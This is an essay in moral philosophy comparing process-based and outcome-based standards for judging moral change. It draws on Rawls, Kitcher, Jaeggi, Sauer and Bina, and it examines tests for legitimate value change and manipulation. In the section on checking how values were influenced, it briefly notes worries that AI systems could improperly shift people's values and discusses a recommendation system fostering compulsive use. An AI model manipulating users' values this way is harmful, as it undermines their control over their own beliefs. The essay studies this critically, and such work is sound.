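# Judging moral change by its process or by its outcome

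## What judging by process and judging by outcome mean

Moral change is a lasting shift, for better or worse, in the moral beliefs, values or norms of a person or group. For example, someone might give up meat out of concern for animals, or a country that used to jail people for homosexuality might come to see nothing wrong with it. According to the outcome criterion, such a change is acceptable if the resulting beliefs, norms or conditions are good enough. According to the process criterion, it is acceptable if it came about in the right way, typically through free, informed and unmanipulated deliberation.

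Moral progress is moral change for the better, and moral regress is change for the worse. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, warn against confusing progress with mere change. A patient who regains weight, for example, has not necessarily made progress towards health. They also require a causal link between the earlier state and the later one. On their account, an architect who makes random alterations and ends up with a better house by luck has not made progress in designing it. Some writers thus include a condition about process in their definition of progress. By contrast, what Dale Jamieson calls the "naïve conception", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, requires only that a later state of affairs be better than an earlier one, or that right acts become more common. Other theories locate progress in the method by which people revise their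 norms.

Musschenga and Meynen divide morality into four components, any of which can change: the moral code (values, principles, rules and judgements), the motives and emotions from which people act, their actions and habits, and the institutions of the group. They expect real progress to reach all four eventually. But a new law can change people's conduct within a week without changing their beliefs.

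### The basic terms

Deliberation means deciding by exchanging reasons among people who are free to speak, disagree and change their minds. Coercion means securing compliance by force or by the threat of a serious cost. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Immanuel Kant counts any restriction on a person's freedom to pursue their own ends as coercion, so every right one person holds coerces everyone else a little. Judging a moral change requires the narrower sense, because under Kant's sense every society with property or contracts would fail a test that rules out coercion.

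Manipulation is influence that works by tricking, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Trickery, pressure and the bypassing of reason are three rival definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes problems with some of them. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target can hardly fail to notice them, yet people commonly call both manipulative. If it has to bypass reason entirely, then almost nothing qualifies except hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined.

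A change or decision is legitimate if it was properly made, whether or not its content is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state is just if its social order promotes every citizen's freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, and that it can be either one without the other. John Rawls agreed that institutions could be legitimate and unjust, but he thought just institutions were necessarily legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber used the word purely descriptively, calling a regime legitimate if the people under it believe in it. It is easy to use Weber's sense by accident, and in that sense even a rule that was simply imposed can become legitimate, because people can come to believe in it.

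Authority is the power of a decision to create a duty to comply, even for those who think it mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. If the body that enacts the limit has authority, drivers have a duty to keep to it because that body enacted it, even if they are sure that 60 would be just as safe. Many philosophers think that if a body is legitimate, people have this duty to obey it. William Edmundson disagrees. He holds that a legitimate state is justified in issuing its directives, but that people have a duty to obey them only if further conditions are met.

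### The four combinations

Since a process can be good or bad, and a result can be good or bad, there are four combinations.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | After a year of open meetings, a town agrees to let women sit on its council. | After equally open meetings and a fair vote, a town bars the children of a religious minority from its school. |
| **Bad process** | A governor's soldiers force a village to stop turning widows out of their homes. | A government broadcasts lies about a minority until its neighbours come to hate it and drive it out. |

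The two criteria give the same result for the women on the council and the lying broadcasts. They conflict over the fair vote that excludes children and the soldiers who protect widows, and most of the hard historical cases are like one of these two. Examples include the British Empire's suppression of sati (the burning of widows) and of the slave trade, and the Allied re-education of occupied Germany and Japan.

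Real cases rarely fit neatly into one cell. A debate may be free but badly informed, or open to men but not to women. Outcomes can also be mixed. Musschenga and Meynen imagine a Latin American government that moves a people out of the Amazon forest to mine gold or drill for oil. The welfare of the society as a whole may rise, but a unique way of life disappears. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom they quote, thinks that one can sometimes subtract such losses from the gains, but that at other times no common scale exists and no overall judgement is possible.

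### One village, four questions

In a hypothetical farming village, custom lets a dead man's brothers take over his house and requires his widow to leave. A provincial governor whom the villagers did not choose ends the custom by decree, without consulting anyone. Soldiers stay through the winter, and any family that turns a widow out loses its harvest. The governor's motive is revenue, because a house stays on the tax register if it passes to the widow but drops off if the brothers absorb it. The families obey out of fear, and for years many of them still think the old custom was right. Sixty years later, the soldiers are long gone, widows stay in their homes as a matter of course, and the families' grandchildren find the old custom cruel and are glad it ended.

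People who argue about a case like this often treat four different questions as one. Is the new view better? Did it come about in an acceptable way? Should the result stand now? Is the way it came about evidence that it is better?

Most readers will probably say that the new view is better, and they can say why without mentioning the governor. Ruth Macklin, whose principles Musschenga and Meynen quote, proposes that a society is more morally advanced if it tolerates less suffering and gives more recognition to human dignity. The village has improved on both counts. But the answer depends on the standard, which is usually that of the people judging. Musschenga and Meynen remark that most Dutch people today will agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but that it is doubtful whether the Dutch of the sixteenth century would. Judging others by one's own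 standard is also politically dangerous. Enlightenment thinkers took freedom as the one measure of a civilisation and judged others backward by it, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that ideal of progress then served to rationalise colonial rule. Someone who calls the village's new view better should therefore give an argument about widows and houses that the villagers' grandparents could at least have followed.

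The change does not seem to have come about acceptably, however, because the threat to the harvest was coercion and nobody deliberated. One might reply that the grandchildren's approval puts this right after the fact. Angela Sun's *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (2025) considers a medical version of that reply. A patient agrees to an operation to repair a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves the new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged the patient. Sun is responding to Eric Chwang, who thinks that consent is an attitude of not minding the intervention, and that it makes no difference whether a person adopts it before or after. Sun's argument concerns consent to what others do to one's body, so applying it to customs is a stretch.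 But the village is, if anything, a harder case for Chwang than the nose operation, because the soldiers threatened the grandparents and the approval comes from other people.

Whether the rule should stand now is a decision about people who are alive today. Restoring the old custom would put widows out of their houses and would probably take a new round of threats. A person can condemn the decree without reservation and still want to keep the rule. Timing matters a good deal. One week after the soldiers arrived, someone who thought the new rule better might still have wanted the governor to withdraw the decree and let the village debate it. After sixty years, the villagers have arranged their marriages, debts and inheritances around the new rule. A free vote today could also give the rule a legitimacy it has never had, although it would not change what the governor did.

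The last question is whether the process gives evidence that its result is good. It does so to the extent that it would have gone differently if the result had been worse. A governor who wants revenue will ban a kind custom as readily as a cruel one if it costs the treasury money. The governor's decree is therefore almost no evidence for or against the new view, and the use of soldiers does not show that the widows should have lost their houses. If the villagers had argued for a year, with widows speaking at the meetings, their decision to give up the custom would have been some evidence against it, because a bad argument would have had some chance of failing.

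The grandchildren's gladness adds little evidence that the change was good. Jesse Prinz argues that people tend to approve of the moral values they already hold, so if the governor had enforced the old custom more strictly, the grandchildren might now be glad of that. Even reasonable gladness can mislead. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that a woman who had a child at fourteen can reasonably be glad she did, because she loves that child, and can also recognise that it would have been much better to wait. In the worst case, the change itself produces the approval. Harman imagines a drug that leads the person who takes it to make terrible choices and be happy with every one.

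### What each view says about the village

On a pure process view, the change was unacceptable, and the good it did for widows does not count in its favour. Thomas Christiano describes a counterpart in democratic theory, on which discussion and decision under the right conditions make the results legitimate, whatever they are. If the village had met freely, with the widows taking part as equals, and had decided to keep the custom, someone who holds the pure process view would have to accept that. Today, they would advise making the decision through a proper process and abiding by it.

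On a pure outcome view, the change was acceptable if it left people better off than they would otherwise have been. The judge counts the fear and the lost harvests only as results, weighs them against the widows' security, and ignores the governor's greed. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall defend a view of this type about political institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that legitimacy depends on how closely institutions approach an ideal egalitarian distribution, and that giving up some political equality does not damage legitimacy if it brings that distribution nearer. On an outcome view, if open meetings would have ended the village's custom two years later than the soldiers did, and all else was equal, the soldiers were the better choice.

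On a mixed view, both process and outcome matter. On one version, a change must pass a separate test for each. Allen Buchanan's conditions for recognising a new state have this structure. The state must protect basic human rights, must not have come about through usurpation, and must also behave acceptably towards other states. By analogy, the decree fails because it was imposed, even if it was an improvement. On another version, a fair procedure can settle most questions, but there are outcome constraints, which are limits on what it may decide. For example, it may not remove a basic right. If a widow's claim to her home is such a right, the village could not have kept the custom even by a fair vote. People who accept this constraint may still disagree about whether the governor was entitled to send soldiers. Some may think the widows could not wait for their neighbours to be persuaded,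 while others may object that nobody had tried talking to the village first.

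## Whether a good process is enough to make a change progress

Suppose the villagers had argued about the widows for a year, with everyone free to speak, and had then given up the old custom. The argument may have helped them find a better one. A stronger claim is that the argument is what makes the new custom better. If so, the opposite decision, reached in the same way, would also have been progress.

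In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished procedures that help reach an independently just result from procedures that make a result just. Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard of a just result and a procedure that is certain to meet it. If equal slices of cake are fair, the person who cuts the cake should take the last slice. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but the procedure only tends to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a well-run trial sometimes fails. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and a result is just because people followed the procedure. If gamblers place fair bets and nobody cheats, their winnings and losses are fair.

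Benedict Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, applies the same division to moral change. A procedure could guarantee progress, produce it more or less reliably, or be all that makes a change progress. He mentions two differences between progress and justice. A trial ends with a verdict, but people can keep improving their morality indefinitely. Justice, as Rawls understands it, concerns a society's basic institutions, whereas progress can also happen in individual choices.

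Most people who recommend moral argument probably have the imperfect version in mind, in which reasoning together tends to improve moral beliefs. That is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is thin. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) examines the theory of Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think that people often improve their morality by noticing that they have judged similar cases differently and revising one of the judgements. Kumar and Campbell's experimental support comes from three papers about moral dilemmas in which one person's death saves five. In one experiment, people's ratings of flipping a switch differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale, depending on whether they read that case before or after one about pushing someone to their death. This is a very small effect compared with a society turning against slavery, and psychologists have other explanations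 for the difference. The 2024 paper deals only with reasoning as a direct cause, where large numbers of people argue their way to a new belief. A few people may instead do the reasoning while the rest follow out of conformity, respect for the famous or fear of the law. Such a change has good arguments behind it, but most of the people who went through it did not deliberate.

Defenders of the pure version don't have to show that the procedure tends to find the right answer, because on their view there is no right answer apart from it. Lane sees other attractions. People could try to make progress without first working out the ultimate goals of morality. Historians could explain the success of some reform movements by how closely they followed the right procedure. The theory also doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of human practice. But it assumes that the clearest cases of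 progress were all rough attempts at a single procedure, and they may turn out to have had little in common.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed discourse ethics, the best-known account of morality as the product of a certain kind of discussion. According to his principle of universalization, a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the effects that everyone following it would likely have on each person's interests. The village custom would fail even if only the widows could not accept it. Habermas wants people to actually hold the discussion, because a person thinking alone easily mistakes their own interests for everyone's. He also argues that the rules of discussion are more than his own moral preference, because anyone who seriously tries to convince others already presupposes that everyone with something to contribute may speak and that only the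 better argument should count.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Philip Kitcher's democratic contractualism is close to Habermas's theory, but Kitcher takes his rules from history and expects people to keep revising them. He starts from three cases, which Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* lists as the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love. Though the last was fairly quick, he thinks that such changes were needlessly slow and unsteady and that a better method would have helped.

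The method is an ideal conversation in which everyone the decision might affect takes part, has the best available factual information, and regards the others with sympathy and as equals.

The conversation also follows an order, which Lane compares to that of a well-run meeting. In the village, it might begin when a widow says she should not have to leave her house. The next step is to ask whether people talking under the three conditions would agree that her situation is an urgent problem. If they would, their agreement in effect seconds her motion, and the matter becomes an action item. People then make proposals and try them out, such as letting the widow keep the house for life and having the brothers inherit it after her. The inquiry ends when everyone affected would endorse the response, again under the three conditions. Kitcher admits that it would be silly to assemble a group every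 time somebody faces a moral problem. A person deliberating alone should try to follow the course the group's conversation would take.

A response that passes is justified, but Kitcher counts the change as progressive only if it "would be retained in an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions". That is, people who kept holding such conversations, with new information and new complaints, would never reverse it. He defines moral truth in the same way, as whatever remains stable in the long run when people use the right method. So when the village decides, nobody can be certain that it has made progress.

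If a change has to come out of an actual conversation, the governor's decree was not progress, because there was no conversation. If it is enough that an ideal conversation would have endorsed and kept the new rule, the decree may well have been progress, despite the soldiers. Lane takes Kitcher to mean that the procedure produces the progress. But Federico Bina's *Normative Ethics and Agency in Progress* quotes Kitcher as saying that most social progress "has been achieved blindly or accidentally". If a hypothetical conversation is enough, a theory can be purely procedural and still give us almost no way to judge whether a real change came about acceptably. Someone who cares how the villagers were treated therefore needs to require an actual conversation, or else object to the soldiers on separate grounds.

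### When nobody complains

Lane sets two tests for any theory on which the procedure alone makes a change progress. The first starts from the common belief that progress is obligatory, so people do wrong if they could make some moral progress without serious moral loss and do nothing. The theory has to explain why this is wrong without appealing to a standard outside the procedure. That is easy if a widow has complained and her neighbours have ignored her, because they have shut her out of the conversation. It is harder if nobody has complained.

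Kitcher calls the problem false consciousness. A community believes that certain ways of life suit one group but not another. Some members of the second group could do well in the life that is closed to them, but at least some of them agree that it is not for them. In the extreme case, everyone agrees. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive, meaning that limited options have shaped what the person wants. Daniel Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, gives the example of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. Some of them believed that they had earned their position by their actions in a past life and that accepting its duties would bring them a better position in the next. If every widow in the village thinks it proper to leave, the question of their houses never gets onto Kitcher's agenda, however sympathetic their neighbours are.

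Kitcher answers that societies should periodically check whether such restrictions are justified, even if nobody has challenged them. Lane asks where the duty to check comes from. The requirement of good information solves part of the problem. It would correct a belief that the custom is a law of nature, or that it serves everyone when it serves only the brothers. It would also expose self-fulfilling beliefs, such as the belief that women are not clever enough for school in a place that never teaches them. The difficult case is a moral conviction that people still hold after correcting all such mistakes.

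Even if the widows hold this conviction only because men with power over them taught it to them, that does not show that it would fail in a better conversation. People who acquired a belief under coercion may say, perhaps correctly, that they would have come to it anyway. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can reply that indoctrination is a poor way of finding them, but pure proceduralists cannot, because on their view there are no such facts to find. They also cannot say that unquestioning deference to men puts the village at risk of going morally wrong, since that too requires a standard by which the village could go wrong while following the procedure.

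Lane concludes that Kitcher must either bring in an outside standard, which turns his theory into perfect or imperfect proceduralism, or accept that where nobody perceives a problem, nobody is to blame for failing to make progress. Lane prefers the second option. He thinks people almost always need someone else to tell them that something is morally wrong.

The second option is harder to accept the more often nobody complains. Hanno Sauer's *Trust the Process* (2025) argues that the people who thought slavery, foot binding or human sacrifice was fine were usually a small elite, which did not include the slaves. If he is right, total agreement is rare, and most of what looks like agreement is complaint that nobody wrote down. The requirement that everyone affected takes part would then deal with most cases. But blamelessness hardly seems enough in the cases that remain. A village where the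 widows have learned to walk out quietly seems to have a worse problem than one where they still protest, yet Lane's preferred option implies that it has no problem.

### Why the change should matter

The second test is that moral progress must matter in itself. Lane says that alphabetizing one's books is not moral progress because it does not matter enough, whereas nobody can intelligibly deny that the abolition of slavery was. A standard outside the procedure, if there is one, can explain this difference, but a pure proceduralist has to explain it by the procedure alone.

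Kitcher traces the importance of the ideal conversation to the origin of ethics. Early humans cared about one another enough to live in groups but not enough to avoid constant trouble, so they invented rules to make up for their limited sympathy. People today have the same weakness and still need a way to settle the conflicts it causes. The ideal conversation meets that need, and its results matter because, like the early rules, they make up for limited sympathy.

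Lane objects that this explanation is ambiguous. It could mean that our ancestors wanted to avoid the unpleasantness and danger of living among selfish people, in which case morality is a means to a comfortable life and the theory addresses what is useful instead of what is right. It could also mean that extending our concern for others is good in itself, but that is already a moral standard, and it does not come from the procedure. In support, Lane cites Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who say that one can always sensibly ask whether making up for limited altruism is all we should ultimately care about.

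He does not think that this refutes pure proceduralism. Some facts, such as those about money and marriage, exist only because people take part in a shared practice, and Lane suggests that moral facts might be similar. A procedure could then create moral facts instead of discovering them. But slavery was a shared practice too. Slaveholders, courts and banks together made it a fact that one person owned another, and this did not make the ownership right. The proceduralist would again need something besides the practice to say which practices create moral facts and which create only property.

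### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also thinks that progress lies in how a change happens. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) describes progress as a process of learning from crises. People solve one problem, the solution creates another, and they find out what is better as they go. The inventor of the telephone, for example, was not working towards the smartphone. She contrasts this with a hike to a summit, where every kilometre towards the top counts as progress because the walker already knows the goal. She therefore reverses the usual order of explanation and holds that we understand what is good by understanding progress.

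However, solving a problem does not by itself count as progress. If the rains fail and people starve, the famine is what Jaeggi calls a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs keeps it from responding sensibly. Progress and regression happen at this second level. A society progresses if it becomes better at learning, and it regresses if something blocks its learning or it unlearns what it knew. Suddenly gaining an ability does not count as progress. Jaeggi says that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be odd to say she had made progress in flying.

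Jaeggi has a political reason for not judging changes by their content. If all societies are heading for the same destination, those further along can claim the right to lead the rest there by force, as colonial powers did. If progress instead depends on how people respond to their own crises, there can be many paths, and one can say that Europe regressed into fascism without placing every other society on the same scale. But Michael Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that her account cannot support judgements about particular changes unless it gives liberal values a privileged place.

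Sauer thinks the political worry is mistaken. Saying that adults read better than seven-year-olds does not commit anyone to using force against children. Similarly, someone can think a society is morally worse for tolerating marital rape and still oppose intervention, because interventions tend to end in violence and because the people living there are often trapped by institutions they did not choose. He adds that a process standard also ranks societies, since if progress is learning, societies that have learned less have progressed less, and an empire could use that as its excuse. He seems right. Jaeggi can reply that she compares a society mainly with its own past, but she also says that some criteria for the quality of learning apply across contexts, and a would-be coloniser could appeal to those.

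He also denies that learning is necessary for progress. Sauer says that when governments banned thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, or opened marriage to gay couples, people made things better, but nobody's capacity to solve problems had grown. Thalidomide is a poor example for him. Doctors noticed the pattern of defects, manufacturers withdrew the drug, and the United States tightened its rules for approving new drugs in 1962. This looks very much like a society fixing a second-order problem. Gay marriage is a better example, since marriage already existed and the law only let more people into it. But Sauer himself says there had been no good reason to keep gay couples out, and a defender of Jaeggi could say that the majority had to learn this, often from social movements.

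Sauer's better argument is that a person who stops taking crystal meth is better off even if someone locked them up to make them stop. Jaeggi could grant that the person is better off but deny that this is progress, just as she denies that suddenly being able to fly would be progress. Much of the disagreement would then be about the word "progress". But she also says that we understand the good through progress. If the forced change is an improvement before anybody has learned anything, then some standard of improvement does not come from learning.

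### The Wannsee Conference

Sauer also argues that learning is not sufficient for progress. At the Wannsee Conference in January 1942, fifteen senior Nazi officials met in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. They pooled what they knew and applied it to what they regarded as a problem. If progress were learning from experience to solve problems, he says, the conference would count as progress.

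Jaeggi's summary gives her grounds to resist this. She warns that if success meant only making things function again, regressive solutions could also qualify, at least at first glance, and she counts fascism as regression. She would presumably say that the officials had improved a method while refusing to examine the beliefs that made them see Jews as a problem. Her summary is not a reply to Sauer, though. The issue's contents page, *Frontmatter* (2025), lists the summary and seven commentaries, including his, but no response from her, and the next issue of *Analyse & Kritik* (2026) doesn't contain one either.

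The presumed answer still has a gap. A murderous bureaucracy can study its own failures, reorganise its offices and become much better at learning. Anyone who says it was still blocked has to say what it was failing to learn. The obvious answer is that it would not listen to the people it was killing. In Jaeggi's own summary, the standard sometimes seems to be about content rather than process. She writes that growth in productive forces that does not go well for individuals, or for the world, "is simply not progress".

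Kitcher's conditions exclude the conference more directly. The people it affected most were absent, and the officials neither sympathized with them nor regarded them as equals. The same conditions also handle Wilkinson's example of a totalitarian regime that faces a protest and can either negotiate or send the protesters to camps. Either course makes the problem disappear, but the protesters would not endorse being sent to camps. So the Wannsee conference is a counterexample to the idea that any successful joint problem-solving is progress, but not to Kitcher's or Habermas's account.

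But the requirement to include everyone affected seems to be a moral judgement about content itself. The usual reason for including people is that their interests count equally, which is what the officials denied. Someone also has to decide who "everyone" is. Animals and future generations cannot attend a meeting, and whether anyone speaks for them will largely determine what the meeting concludes about factory farming. Lane notes that Kitcher deals only briefly with the question of who should be included.

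Habermas would say the requirement comes from the nature of argument. That answer may work against someone who has begun to argue with the people affected, but not against officials who talk only to one another and never try to convince their victims of anything. Kitcher would say the requirement comes from history. But he finds it by studying abolitionists and feminists, whom he chose because he already thought they were right. A historian who admired the slaveholders would study different people and might recommend a different method.

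The requirement is still a much more limited judgement than a verdict on a particular custom. Two villagers who disagree about inheritance may agree that widows should have a say in it, which gives them a way to proceed despite their disagreement. A fair process is therefore valuable to them, and it may also give them a reason to accept a vote they lose, but that does not make it the source of all moral standards. The main thing wrong with the Wannsee Conference was the murder it planned, not who attended. The victims should have had a say because murdering them was wrong, and it would have been wrong however the meeting was run.

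### Agency as a cause and as a result

If some judgement of content is unavoidable, the best choice might be one that also explains why process matters. Bina proposes agency and autonomy in making decisions. He means the ability to imagine other goals and ways of acting, weigh the reasons for them, revise one's values in the light of new information, and act on the result without being ruled by habit or social pressure. A change can be progress because it leaves people with more of this ability, or because people used the ability to bring it about. The clearest cases, such as the emancipation of women, are progress for both reasons.

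This allows for progress by accident. The Black Death killed so many workers in fourteenth-century Europe that the survivors could demand higher wages, which weakened the feudal lords and eventually gave ordinary people more freedom. Bina counts that as progress, but a lesser kind than change that people fought for and understood. He does not count a lucky rise in welfare that leaves people no more able to run their lives, but he does count a deliberate effort to help the worst-off, even if it raises only their welfare.

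Bina says in summary that either route is sufficient for progress, but his own examples do not support this. He denies that it is progress when people deliberately bring the better-off down to the level of the worst-off and nobody gains, or when authoritarian campaigns leave everybody with less agency. The campaigns might not count because they ignore other people's perspectives and so involve little agency in his sense, but this cannot explain why he rejects levelling down even when it is "clearly agency-driven". A good cause therefore seems to need at least some good result to count as progress. Since a good enough result counts whatever its cause, his position is mixed but leans towards outcomes.

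This view handles the cases that pure proceduralists struggled with. The Wannsee Conference does not count as progress because murder destroys the victims' agency. Widows who leave their homes without protest are still worse off than widows who can choose, and we can judge this even if no one complains. Bina makes the same point about a gentle form of slavery in which the slaves are content because they can see no alternative. He has more difficulty with animals, most of which cannot revise their values. He suggests that treating them better is progress chiefly because people exercise their own agency in bringing it about, but its value seems to lie more in the benefit to the animals.

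Jaeggi's worry also applies here. A community that values obedience or tradition over independent choice will see agency as a foreign standard, and it will be right that agency is not neutral. Bina replies that agency at least leaves people free to criticise any standard, including agency itself.

On his account, the governor's decree was modest progress. Widows who keep their houses can now decide where to live and whether to remarry, although the governor wanted only the tax. If the villagers had reached the same rule after a year of open argument, the change would have been a fuller case of progress, because they would also have known why they were making it.

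## Checking how each person's values were influenced

Even if a village argues openly for a year, someone may have tricked or frightened some of the villagers into their opinions. Anyone judging the change therefore has to ask how each villager came to think as they do. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, offers a test for this. Ammann mainly worries that AI systems could cause improper changes in people's values or block proper ones, as she also argued at a 2023 workshop in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. But the test applies to any kind of influence.

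Ammann also judges the legitimacy of a value change by its process, partly because people, like the village's grandchildren, judge such a change by standards that the change itself has altered. She argues that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she offers this test as a starting point for a fuller theory.

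### Three people who come to love jazz

Jazz bores Daniel. He fell asleep at a concert he went to with a friend, but he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually comes to love jazz as much as his friend does. Nobody made him do any of this, and he could have given up at any point. Ammann thinks this change is legitimate.

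Elsa has no taste for jazz either until she joins a cult that reveres it. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love jazz, and they work on her. Even if she chooses to go to the first few meetings, the cult's methods then take away most of her control. Ammann thinks the change in Elsa is illegitimate. Ammann can't be objecting to the taste itself, since Daniel ends up with the same harmless one.

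Finley has no opinion about jazz. A video platform's recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed with it, going to concerts and reading books on the subject. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley didn't set out to explore jazz, the company designed the system largely to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But the system weakened Finley's control far less than the cult weakened Elsa's.

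Finley's lack of initial interest seems the weakest of these grounds for suspicion. People often discover what they later love by accident, and few people would worry about a love of jazz that began with a neighbour's radio. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommendation systems can improve as well as harm people's capacity to be their authentic selves, and Finley may have had a taste for jazz that nothing else in their life had brought out. The compulsion matters more, because if Finley tried to take a month off from the videos and couldn't, we would have reason to doubt that Finley was in charge of the change.

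One reader of Ammann's essays replied that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group, at first as a sort of mask, and that this is fine. Most friendships would fail a test that ruled this out. But Daniel's friend and Elsa's cult would respond differently if Daniel or Elsa lost interest. The friend would presumably find somebody else to go to concerts with.

### Aiming at a value one does not yet have

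It is hard to see how Daniel could direct his own change. If he doesn't yet see the value of jazz, that value can hardly be his reason for listening, but if he listens only to please his friend, he is not really trying to appreciate jazz. Agnes Callard raises the same problem about a music appreciation class in an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018).

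Callard answers that people can act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value they hope to understand better. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains the idea with two students he names Brad and Jane. Brad takes a music class for the grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate music. Jane wants the grade too, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any route to a good grade that didn't help her appreciate music. According to Callard, Jane has a single reason with two faces, one reflecting what appeals to her now and the other reflecting the person she is trying to become.

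Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this kind of change aspiration. She contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person acquires skills or habits that serve values they already have, and with changes that other people cause in a person.

Katsafanas doubts that explaining Jane's case takes a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed more to enjoy, until he loved it for its own sake. Ordinary reasons explain every stage. Jane, too, can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why. Katsafanas seems right, but a judge can use the contrast between Brad and Jane either way. Someone who turns down a shortcut to the reward because it would leave out the value is probably directing the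 change.

The change is still Jane's own if she gets help. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they know their own idea of the value is inadequate. She says they need parents, teachers and coaches. This need also makes them easy to exploit. A cult leader can promise newcomers that they will understand later, just as a music teacher can, and Elsa may have arrived with the same curiosity as Daniel. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what the helpers do.

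### Whether an honest photograph can manipulate

On 2 September 2015, news outlets around the world showed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way from Turkey to Greece. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. Slovic, Vastfjall and colleagues (2016) found in *Iconic photographs and the ebb and flow of empathic response* that the picture of one child affected people more than reports of hundreds of thousands of deaths.

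Suppose a campaigner shows the picture to a woman who already knows that children are drowning. The picture is genuine and the caption is accurate. She is deeply moved and decides that her country should take in more refugees. Whether the campaigner has manipulated her depends on how manipulation is defined.

If manipulation means hidden influence, the picture did not manipulate her, because she knows exactly what moved her. If it means any influence that bypasses reason by working on feeling instead of giving new facts or arguments, the picture was manipulative. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this broad definition would also cover many appeals to the Golden Rule, which work by getting people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions. It is hard to accept a theory of moral change that counts such appeals as manipulation. Kitcher's ideal conversation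 even requires people to sympathize with one another.

On the trickery account, influence is manipulative if it leaves someone with a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Grief is a fitting response to a drowned child, so showing her the picture isn't manipulative unless it makes her think only about toddlers when most of the people her country would admit are adults. Some versions depend on the influencer's state of mind instead. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. On her view, a campaigner who privately thinks that one child's death is a bad reason to change the law, but uses the picture because it works, is manipulating people. A campaigner who sincerely thinks it is a good reason could show them the same picture without manipulating them.

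On the pressure account, the picture itself is harmless because the woman faces no penalty for remaining unmoved. That changes if her friends start calling anyone who hesitates heartless.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it "fails where it matters most". Michael Klenk's alternative, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reason for changing. This fits Finley's case well, because a platform that selects whatever keeps people watching may teach Finley a lot about jazz, but only by luck. Massimo Renzo adds that a manipulator can get someone to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. If so, showing that the woman's new opinion is correct would not clear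 the campaigner of manipulation.

American judges have disagreed about a similar question over pictures on cigarette packets. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, struck down a set of pictures chosen by the Food and Drug Administration, and its objections resemble all three accounts. The judges worried about trickery, because a picture of a man smoking through a hole in his throat might suggest that this operation was a common result of smoking. They also thought the pictures aimed mainly at emotion and would "browbeat consumers into quitting". Smith (2024), writing for another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, took the opposite view of a newer set. He held that an emotional reaction has no bearing on whether a statement is true, and quoted an earlier ruling that facts can "even overwhelm reason" without becoming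 opinions. The newer pictures are still on hold. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports that the same court upheld their postponement in August 2026, in a decision about the limits of the agency's statutory powers.

These cases are about what a government may force companies to print, not whether it wrongs smokers. The D.C. judges said that nobody doubts the government may use shock and shame to discourage smoking. Still, both rulings are useful here. Smith is right that strong feeling doesn't make a fact false. But he also held that a warning is factual even if it shows an unusual consequence, and such a warning can mislead. Someone who has seen ten true pictures of rare operations may get a false idea of what usually happens to smokers.

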